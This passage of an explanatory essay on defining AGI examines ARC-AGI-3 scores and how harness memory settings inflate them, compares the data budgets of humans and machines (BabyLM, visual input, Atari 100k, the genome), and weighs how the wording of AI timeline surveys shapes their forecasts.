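| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |

Opus 4.6 doubled its score and replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro in first place. The baseline and the cap changed at the same time, so the new baseline may not be the only cause. Neither change explains why GPT-5.4 did worse, because an easier baseline and a higher cap should leave the score for the same play unchanged or raise it. Something else probably changed too, perhaps which runs the foundation scored.

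Scores this low also depend on very few levels. In a set of 55 five-level games, completing one opening level at the baseline adds about 0.12 percentage points to the total, so Opus 4.6's gain was equivalent to about two opening levels. The revision shows that a benchmark's comparison group can change within a month, but the scores are too close to zero to tell how much difference the change made.

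The new baseline may also be less lenient than it sounds. In its September analysis of GPT-6 Astra, the foundation describes the baseline as the median among people who completed the level. If only three of ten testers complete a hard level, the median is the second-best result of the ten, which was the March standard. If all ten complete an easy level, the median falls between the fifth- and sixth-best results. The change therefore matters most on easy levels, which tend to come early and carry the least weight.

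### What the model can remember

Scores rose quickly over the next six months, but some of the increase came from changes to the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. In ARC-AGI-3, the harness sends the model each picture of the game, passes the model's chosen action back, and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still see.

In March, the foundation refused to use specially built harnesses for official scores because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who had prepared it. In the official prompt, the foundation told the model only that it was playing a game, that it should try to win and reply with an action, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn.

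The foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tried them on the rest of the public set. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that success on games a designer has seen does not carry over to new ones. But the game with the large improvement was not one of the three the researchers had targeted, so the Duke harness seems to have helped with some new games and not others.

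OpenAI raised a different objection in July. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model had scored only 7.8% on the official test, and Bigio and Sanders found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its recent moves and the short notes in its replies. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One picture has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 pictures.

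Bigio and Sanders turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score, but its complaint was reasonable because the people in San Francisco could remember why they had made their last move. The settings also work for any long task and, unlike a harness full of hints, contain no advice about the games.

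The foundation now reports results for two harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves its reasoning and compacts longer conversations. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave these scores on the semi-private set, with Astra set to different levels of reasoning effort:

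| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly matters with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter's best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

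In the Standard column, Astra scores twice as high with reasoning effort set to "none" as it does at "low". This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, the Standard scores partly reflect how well a model records its thinking in its replies.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. Those scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimization. ARC Prize's account doesn't support that description, because the adapter changes the model's memory.

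Claims from outside teams call for more caution. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports a score of 99.95% with Opus 5, compared with the model's official 30.16%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, outside teams report their own ARC-AGI-3 scores, which come from a public set of games. A near-perfect score on these games is weak evidence of learning, because the foundation has released a harness that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human games.

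The foundation's two harnesses suit different purposes. Researchers who want to compare models under the same conditions should use the Standard harness, while someone deciding whether to use Astra would care more about how it performs with its normal memory. Defining AGI requires deciding whether memory software is part of the system. Burnell and colleagues would probably include it, since they want to test systems with their built-in tools. The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness as well.

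### Whether few actions mean efficient learning

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. With a gap this large, the choice of human to compare against matters less. On a typical level, Astra would fall behind a stricter baseline only if the person chosen needed about half as many actions as the median player.

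The result surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to keep using their actions more efficiently than machines even after machines could solve the games. Instead, it found that leading models tend either to misunderstand how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, praised "how efficiently it learns" in a statement on OpenAI's launch page.

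Whether the result shows efficient learning depends on which resources one counts. The foundation considered data, time, computing power and risk, and chose the number of actions to stand for all of them. This works well for brute-force players, which are wasteful on all four, but less well for a model that does a lot of computation before each move. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The comparison is rough because the human figure is mostly payment for people's time. The foundation estimates that the electricity to run a human brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

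Chollet's formula also leaves out computing power, but it accounts for what the learner knew beforehand, while RHAE is based only on actions in the new game. Two systems with the same RHAE score could therefore score very differently on his formula if only one had practiced on thousands of similar games.

The games are supposed to prevent this by relying only on core knowledge, but a player can also bring useful habits, such as trying each key once, checking whether a shape blocks movement, and suspecting that a shrinking bar shows how many moves remain. People may have learned these habits from other video games, and a model could have learned them from descriptions of games, program code, or training on games made for the purpose. The foundation tries to discount scores that come from targeting ARC-AGI-3, but a private test set can't show what a company used in training.

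Astra's notes and programs are better evidence that it was working things out as it played. It kept notes on the positions of objects, the lengths of moving parts and the cells that controlled them, in a shorthand it made up for each game. When testers let it run code in a different harness, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, then added programs for fighting guards and predicting patrols as it met them. ARC Prize doesn't compare that run with people, who had no code interpreter or scratch pad. The notes and programs were specific to the games, so Astra can't have memorized all of them from training, but they don't show how much its training had taught it about making such notes.

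The scores therefore support the narrow claim that Astra, with its normal memory, can learn small, unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical person who completes the same levels. That is impressive, and useful to know for someone who needs a quick learner. But the scores don't show that Astra would learn faster than a person who started with the same knowledge.

The claim is also limited to games with fixed rules and definite goals. The foundation says these games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. Its definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, and most of those skills, such as nursing or running a shop, have no definite point at which a person has won.

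ARC-AGI-3 also does not measure continual learning. It scores every game separately, and the notes in the Standard harness last for only one game. A person who played fifty of these games might get better at starting the fifty-first. Evaluators could test whether a machine does the same by giving it the games in a random order, letting it keep what it learned, and checking whether it needs fewer actions in later games.

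## How much data people and machines need

ARC-AGI-3 starts counting actions when a player first sees a game, so its scores leave out whatever the player learned earlier. People who say humans learn from far less data than machines usually include that earlier learning. They may be right or wrong depending on whether they count words, all sensory input, or only the examples of a new task.

### Counting words

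Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which adds up to between 26 and 91 million by age 13. Meta's Llama 4 Scout has the largest of the recent training sets listed in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an online post from 2026, at 40 trillion tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and four tokens make about three English words, so this is roughly 30 trillion words. That is about 300,000 times what a child hears by 13, even if the child's total is rounded up to 100 million.

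The human figure is uncertain because children in some cultures and social groups can hear ten or more times as much speech as children in others. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, quote a much higher estimate of 1.4 billion tokens over ten years, which they call generous. Even by that estimate, the model gets about 29,000 times as much data as a person.

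But the model and the child end up with different abilities. Some of the model's extra text gave it knowledge that a 13-year-old doesn't have, such as how to explain tax law in several languages. It would be fairer to train a model on only as many words as a child encounters and then test what it learned.

### Language models on a child's budget

The BabyLM Challenge has run this test every year since 2023. Entrants train a language model from scratch on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a harder track. A four-year-old has heard about 8 to 28 million words and already speaks in sentences, so the harder track is closer to what children need for basic grammar. About 56% of the original training text was transcribed or scripted speech, and the rest included books and Wikipedia.

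One of the main tests checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence, such as "The cats sleep", than to a faulty one, such as "The cats sleeps". The first challenge attracted more than 30 entries. According to the organizers' summary on Underline, a site for conference talks, the best entries beat leading large language models on tests of grammar, language understanding and linguistic generalization. New training methods and more passes through the text helped most, while presenting easy material first, as a school curriculum does, helped less.

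Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who organized the challenge, conclude that a model can learn robust grammar from a human-sized dataset, though not yet by mechanisms that resemble a child's. A 2024 participant is a little more positive about copying children, writing in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* that some inspiration from human language learning seems to help, as does recombining the text in new ways.

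The BabyLM organizers now limit entrants to ten passes through the text but still don't limit computing power, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and its training method changed which words it hid during training. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) still describes the aim as closing the gap in data efficiency between people and machines. The 2026 edition adds a multilingual track with Dutch and Chinese, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026).

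BabyLM is good evidence that learning grammar does not take trillions of words, but much weaker evidence that machines learn language as efficiently as children. A model in the larger track can process a billion words by making ten passes through its training text, much of which is edited prose that no toddler hears. The grammar test, choosing the better of two sentences, is also easier than holding a conversation, which four-year-olds can do.

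### Counting everything the senses take in

Yann LeCun thinks that word counts leave out most of what a child learns from. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes per second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

He estimated the training text of a large language model at 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read it all. By this count, the child has received over 50 times as much data as the model, which reverses the earlier comparison.

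The result depends heavily on the assumed data rate of the optic nerves. LeCun assumed that each of two million nerve fibers carries 80 bits per second. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* reports averages of 13 and 21 bits per second for two groups of cells in guinea pigs. Rabbit cells responding to flashing spots, which are much simpler than natural scenes, carried only two or three bits per second. The *Dissolving* post uses about 10 bits per second per fiber. It also counts the second eye as adding only 20%, because both eyes see mostly the same things.

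Researchers can also measure the data at other points in the visual system. *The restless brain*, a neuroscience paper, estimates that about 10¹⁰ bits per second reach the retina, 10⁶ leave it, and 10⁴ arrive at the layer of the visual cortex that receives them. The table multiplies each rate by LeCun's 16,000 hours and compares each total with 40 trillion tokens of text, or 80 terabytes at two bytes per token.

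| Where the visual data is measured | Bits per second | Total by age four | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving at the retina | 10¹⁰ | 72,000 terabytes | 900 times as much |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's 2024 figure | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 1,150 terabytes | 14 times as much |
| Optic nerves, corrected in *Dissolving* | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 86 terabytes | About the same |
| Optic nerves, *The restless brain* | 10⁶ | 7 terabytes | About a tenth |
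| Arriving in the visual cortex | 10⁴ | 0.07 terabytes | Less than a thousandth |

LeCun told the podcast he was estimating the information that had reached the visual cortex. If so, the last row applies, and the model has again received far more data than the child. He has since lowered his claim. In The Next Web's 2026 article *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he puts the child's visual data and all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes each, which agrees well with the third row.

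Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who looks at the same wall for an hour receives many megabytes of data but learns very little. Steven Byrnes, replying to the *Dissolving* post, estimates from memory that more than 99% of the brain's sensory data is visual. People blind from birth never receive this data, yet they are just as intelligent as everyone else. This is strong evidence that the volume of visual data doesn't explain human learning. It is weaker evidence against LeCun's broader claim that people learn mainly by observing and acting in the world, because blind children also handle objects, move around and hear what happens. Byrnes adds that a comparison that counts data from all the child's senses should also count all the model's data, including its training images.

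### Counting examples of a new task

The remaining method counts only the examples a person or machine needs to learn something new, leaving out the data each has already learned from.

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, that people also need far less training than AI models to learn a new skill. AI companies hire at least hundreds of experts to write example answers and grading rules for each new skill, whereas someone who can already program doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while reinforcement learning can have a model attempt it hundreds or thousands of times.

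Patel is describing training, which changes a model's parameters. In-context learning, where a model learns from examples in its input, needs far fewer examples. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that putting three examples in a model's input worked as well as training it on 5,000. The same pretrained model can therefore seem to learn quickly or very slowly, depending on the method used. But as the researchers added examples to the input, performance rose, peaked and then fell, with a sharp drop beyond 900, even in larger models, while training on more examples kept improving the models.

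Direct comparisons with people give mixed results. In the number game, a player sees one or more numbers from a hidden group and judges which other numbers belong to it. Someone who sees only 16 may guess that 8 and 32 also belong, because all three are powers of two. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) found that people generalized this way from a single number, while GPT rarely did and needed several examples. The paper's standard was a statistical model that starts with a list of likely concepts and updates their probabilities. Any such list favors players who expect the same concepts, so GPT's narrow guesses may partly reflect different expectations rather than slower learning.

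Learning also depends on choosing what to look at. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared language models with 50 people who took part in a one-hour competition. Models that reasoned at length matched or beat the people at drawing conclusions from the samples they had, but not at deciding what to sample. A learner that chooses its samples badly will need more of them, even if it reasons well about each one.

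Lee and colleagues conclude that models learn much more efficiently from their input than in pretraining, but that a substantial gap with people remains. They try to reduce this gap with a method called sleep. A normal model processes each piece of text once and stores the result. Theirs also pauses at regular intervals to reread the latest text and refine what it stored. On unfamiliar computer code, a model that made one extra pass predicted the text as well as a normal model with 2.1 times as much context, and three extra passes raised that factor to 2.39. The largest of these models had 1.2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and no people took the same test.

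### Two hours of Atari

Video games allow a more direct comparison, because people and programs can have the same amount of practice. In the Atari 100k benchmark, a program gets 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, which is about two hours of play per game and roughly what the human testers had. DQN, an influential earlier program from DeepMind, used about 925 hours of play per game, according to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021).

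*Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the usual way to put the games on one scale:

normalized score = (program's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

A program that plays no better than chance gets 0, and one that matches the human tester gets 1.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first program to average more than 1 after two hours of play. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) introduced another such program, BBF, which played about as well after two hours as DQN did after 256. BBF's result is an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. No program had reached human level on all 26 games without far more than two hours of play.

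That was still true of EfficientZero V2 in 2024, whose results the *Dissolving* post goes through game by game. Its average was 2.43 and its median 1.29, but it beat the human score on only 15 of the 26 games. It scored about 62,000 in Asterix to the human's 8,500, but only 100 to the human's 70,000 in Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before earning any points. The human outscored every deep learning program in the comparison on nine games, most of which involve mazes, long searches or rare rewards. The claim of "human-level Atari in two hours" therefore holds for the average score but not for about a third of the games.

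A count of steps also leaves out the practice these programs do without playing. EfficientZero V2 learns to predict how a game will respond, plans with those predictions and studies its old games again. Byrnes objects to ignoring this practice when comparing machines with people. DeepMind's AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself. Even if it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could imagine the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million important. People replay events in their heads too, but he points out that they pay little attention to anything else meanwhile. For a robot maker with plenty of computing power but few robots, though, only the number of real attempts matters.

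### Pretraining as evolution

The human testers also started with prior knowledge. The *Dissolving* post describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues altered a simple platform game to hide the cues people rely on, such as what a ladder or an enemy looks like. People normally finished the game in under two minutes. With the main visual cues hidden, they took more than 20 minutes and explored almost at random. Hiding the cues had little effect on a program that had never relied on most of them. Much of the human advantage in such games evidently comes from prior knowledge.

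Some of those priors may come from evolution. If so, it seems unfair to compare a child's thirteen years with a model's whole training, because the child also benefits from hundreds of millions of years of selection. On this view, pretraining is the machine's version of evolution, and only the data the model learns from afterward should count.

The main objection is that the genome is too small to contain anything like a pretrained model. It has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it takes two bits, and the total is 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which is right if each letter takes a full byte.) Large language models take up terabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a complete list of where the connections lead would need 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, 600,000 times what the genome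 can hold. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the mismatch at a factor of at least a million and calls it the genomic bottleneck. The genome therefore has to contain general rules for growing a brain instead of a plan of the finished wiring.

A small amount of inherited information can contribute a lot. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) used a small network to generate the connections of a larger one. The larger network did as well on both test tasks as one whose connections the researchers had trained directly. Good priors can also greatly reduce the experience a learner needs. If a learner has to find the right rule among a billion, and each example eliminates half of those that remain, it needs 30 examples. If 20 bits of inherited information have narrowed the list to about a thousand, it needs ten. The saving is larger when examples are repetitive or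 noisy, as they usually are in life, because each one eliminates fewer rules.

Evolution may also have improved the way people learn. Adam Marblestone suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that evolution gave the brain many specialized loss functions (measures of error that a learner tries to reduce), which become active in different regions at different ages. These could help a child learn much more from the same experience without any of that knowledge being built in. But a better way of learning is part of what sample efficiency is supposed to measure, and Chollet, for one, does not want evaluators to subtract it.

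The analogy also fails because evolution and pretraining produce different things. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects evolution as an analogy for AI training and contrasts evolution with what animals learn within a lifetime. An animal's experience does not enter its genes, so each generation has to learn again. Pretraining stores what it extracts from the data directly in the model's parameters, including French vocabulary and the dates of battles. Babies are born with neither, and they can learn any language they grow up with. At most, evolution corresponds to the small part of pretraining that gives a model general habits of learning, along with the work of the engineers who designed the model.

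### Pretraining as childhood

What a child learns is a closer match for what a model learns in training. Both pick up language, facts and general skills that make later learning faster. The *Dissolving* post argues that thirty hours is only the time people take to adapt to driving after nearly two decades of learning to see, move and predict what others will do.

In reply, Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have still needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data, even if all those years count as practice. A rough calculation supports his estimate. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, while Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its driving software on. At 30 miles an hour, that is over 300 million hours, or about 3,600 times as much. However, Tesla doesn't necessarily train on every mile, and its software has to fit on a small computer in the car,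 which may make it learn more slowly than a larger model would.

Byrnes has a better argument because it doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If childhood were equivalent to pretraining, engineers could give a general learning program 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then teach it to drive in 30 hours. No existing program can do this, and Byrnes thinks companies would already have done it if they could. The post gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which is still a lot more than 30 hours.

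Children can also ask questions, test their guesses and get immediate feedback on their mistakes, while a model in pretraining is trained on text that someone else chose. Pretraining supplies some of what people get from evolution, much of what they get from childhood, and more factual knowledge than anyone could acquire in a lifetime, so it has no exact counterpart in human life.

For a definition of AGI, the point at which one starts counting data should depend on the claim. Someone who says that machines learn a language less efficiently than children should count the words each receives from the beginning. Someone who wants to know how quickly a system would learn a new job should start counting on its first day at work and state what it already knew. Using one starting point for the person and the other for the machine produces the most extreme ratios, as when a teenager's hours of driving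 lessons are compared with all the data a car company has ever recorded.

### Whether size explains the gap

The *Dissolving* post suggests that people may learn from less data partly because the brain is so large. Larger models need less data to reach the same accuracy. The brain has perhaps 150 trillion connections, about 15 times the rumored number of parameters in one of the largest language models, though a connection and a parameter may not be equivalent.

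Patel tests this idea with a formula from a 2022 study known as Chinchilla, which describes a language model's average prediction error, or loss:

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The study estimated the constants *A*, *B*, *α* and *β*, with *α* about 0.34 and *β* about 0.28.

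The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. At the best division of a fixed budget, a 1% increase in parameters reduces the loss by as much as a 1% increase in data, so

*α* × *A* / *N*^*α* = *β* × *B* / *D*^*β*

The parameter term is therefore 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term. With infinitely many parameters it would disappear, and the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. The model would then need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data, which Patel rounds to ten. If the brain follows the same formula, size alone can't explain a gap of a factor of tens of thousands, so he concludes that the brain follows a different one.

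That conclusion goes slightly too far. The formula comes from models much smaller than the brain, and it may not hold at the brain's size. It also compares learners that reach the same loss, which a child and a language model don't. According to the *Dissolving* post, models from 2022 were already better than people at predicting the next word. No amount of reading brings a person to that level, so the formula can't measure how much less data people need to reach it.

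### One training run, many copies

Poor sample efficiency may matter little to a company that sells AI. Patel observes that a person who had to read all the public code on the internet before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training. But a company has to train a model only once and can then spread the cost over billions of conversations.

The cost of a task is roughly

cost per task = training cost / number of tasks + cost of running the model once

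In a hypothetical example, it costs $50 million to teach a model a bookkeeping skill that a person could learn in a $5,000 course. The model's training costs 10,000 times as much, but it adds only 50 cents per task over 100 million tasks, while the person's course adds $5 per task over a thousand tasks. A very slow learner can therefore still be the cheaper worker. The *Dissolving* post concludes that rapid automation would be possible even if machines always needed 100 times as much data as people.

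The same reasoning can justify using more computation in training to make a model learn faster later. With three extra passes, Lee and colleagues' method takes about four times as much computation in training but slows the finished model by only about 8%. A company does the extra training computation once, but the slowdown affects every use of the model.

Copying doesn't make the original any better at learning. A system that needed 5,000 lessons is still a slow learner when a million copies of it are at work, so the argument helps a machine meet a performance definition and is irrelevant to a learning definition. It also has less force in practice when the number of tasks is small or the data doesn't exist:

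- If only 20 people in the world repair a certain kind of antique organ, a $50 million training run would cost $2.5 million for each of them.
- A company's unwritten rules for handling its oldest customers are useful only to that company, so it can't share the cost of training with others, and it may not want to hand over the records.
- When a government changes its tax forms, nobody has thousands of worked examples on the first morning. An experienced accountant can start from the instructions.

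In-context learning helps with all three, because users can put the organ's manual, the company's rules or the new tax instructions into the model's input. This works best when someone has written down what the model needs to know, and less well for robots, which need skills that no one has written down. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work on their own.

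## What each definition implies for forecasts and for today's systems

A machine that needs thousands of lessons to learn each job could still do most of the world's office work, and most forecasts of AGI would count it as AGI. Forecasters usually ask when machines will reach some level of performance, however much training they need. That level varies widely between forecasts.

### What forecasters are asked

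Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor is the point at which, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. The comparison group is "human workers" of unspecified skill. Neither milestone requires a single general system, so a collection of specialized machines could meet either one, even if none of them could learn another's job.

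The question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) specifies a machine that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This standard demands more skill than "human workers" suggests but covers a narrower range of work.

Metaculus defines AGI by specific tests. Its "weakly general" system must pass a typed Turing test, get 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns, reach the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The SAT and Atari conditions also limit practice, to fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data and less than 100 hours of play, so learning efficiency is a small part of this definition. Metaculus's "general" system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, answer expert questions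 in many subjects, solve programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car. Because of the car requirement, slow progress in robotics could delay the arrival of a "general" system by years after the software is ready.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." (quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). The definition doesn't specify which humans, and it requires only most work, whereas HLMI requires every task.

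The latest AI Impacts results come from a survey that ran in December 2024 and appeared in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The table sets them beside the other forecasts:

| Milestone | Comparison group | Date by which it is as likely as not | When asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Human workers, at every task | 2042 | December 2024 |
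| Full automation of labor | Human workers, in every occupation | 2098 | December 2024 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 90th-percentile professionals, in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Students, and people in typed conversation | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| General AI (Metaculus) | People in a two-hour conversation, plus fixed pass marks | October 2032 | July 2026 |

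These dates come with different conditions. The HLMI question assumes that science continues without major disruption. The institute's dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which its panel gave a median chance of 80%. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% only some years later. (Combining medians in this way is approximate.)

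The institute's panelists are also predicting whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which is slightly different from predicting whether it will exist. Similar wording has already led one report to mistakenly present an answer about rapid AI progress as a plain probability, according to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The institute corrected it to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to judge, in 2030, that progress had been rapid. An expert could be certain that progress would be slow and still expect 23% of colleagues to disagree.

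### One survey, two dates

The best evidence that wording matters comes from the 2023 survey described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In that survey, 1,714 researchers answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the question about full automation of labor. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views about AI. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the survey team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves for each question. The averaged curves reach 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation.

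In all four surveys, researchers predicted that full automation of occupations would come decades after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. But occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. The gap between the two predictions was 77 years in the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 104 years in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

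Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they list several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue undisturbed. That difference could explain the whole gap only if many respondents thought a major disruption fairly likely. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or may have taken full automation to require that companies adopt the machines.

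The order of the questions is another possible explanation. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimated dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of one of the hardest jobs to automate is likely to give a later date for automating all jobs. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, fields close to their own work.

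In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asks whether researchers really expect machines that are better than people at everything to exist for generations before they take over all the jobs. No respondent has to believe this, because different people were asked when each of the two would happen. But if both questions describe nearly the same event, at least one of the forecast dates is badly wrong.

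*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences about machines' ability to do the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent thought machines could feasibly do 40% of these tasks in five years and 60% in ten, which puts the halfway point around 2026. The median forecast for a 50% chance that machines could do 90% of them was 25 years, or 2043, and for 99% it was 50 years, or 2068. In these forecasts, going from 90% to 99% takes as long as reaching 90%. A definition like OpenAI's, which requires "most" work, could therefore be met decades before one that requires all of it, even if everyone agrees about the technology.

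### Gaps that definitions don't explain

Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement about AGI, because forecasts also differ widely when the definition is the same.

AI Impacts asked about HLMI in two formats, using the same definition in both. Some respondents gave the year by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving, and others gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 or 50 years. The 50% point was 2040 (17 years away) in the first format and 2057 (34 years away) in the second. The published forecast of 2047 weights the two formats equally because nobody knows which is more accurate. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the curve-fitting and averaging also depend on the analyst's judgment.

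Forecasts also vary with who is asked. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest did. In the 2018 survey, attendees of a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than attendees of the two general conferences.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) found a much larger difference when it put the same questions to US adults and to staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The second result is harder to interpret because a programmer and a roofer asked about their own work are forecasting different things. A Nobel-level discovery is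 much the same event for every respondent, so most of the gap on that question must come from different beliefs about AI. The staff see new systems before the public does, but people who expect AI to be powerful are also more likely to choose to work on it.

A survey's result can therefore depend on who is missing from it. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six academic venues in 2023 to take its 2024 survey. About 10% responded, giving 1,580 usable answers. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less than they used to. If those researchers are as optimistic as Anthropic's staff, a fuller sample would have given earlier dates.

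Differences in definition do not easily explain even the order of the dates in the table. HLMI includes physical work and requires the machines to be cheaper than people, while the institute's question requires neither, yet the HLMI date is eight years earlier. The institute's higher standard of skill may account for some of this, but so may its different panel, its later survey date and its condition about 2100. The HLMI date itself moved forward by about 18 years between 2022 and 2024, although its definition did not change.

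### Skill now and speed of learning

None of these questions separates what a machine can do from how efficiently it learns. The two can vary independently, which gives four kinds of system:

| | Learns inefficiently | Learns efficiently |
|---|---|---|
| **High skill now** | AGI by performance definitions, such as OpenAI's Charter or the Forecasting Research Institute's. Not AGI by Chollet's approach. | AGI by both kinds of definition, if the skill and the learning cover enough tasks. |
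| **Low skill now** | Not AGI, although Morris and colleagues might call it "Emerging AGI". | AGI by a learning definition, such as the ARC Prize Foundation's or Byrnes's. Not AGI by performance definitions. |

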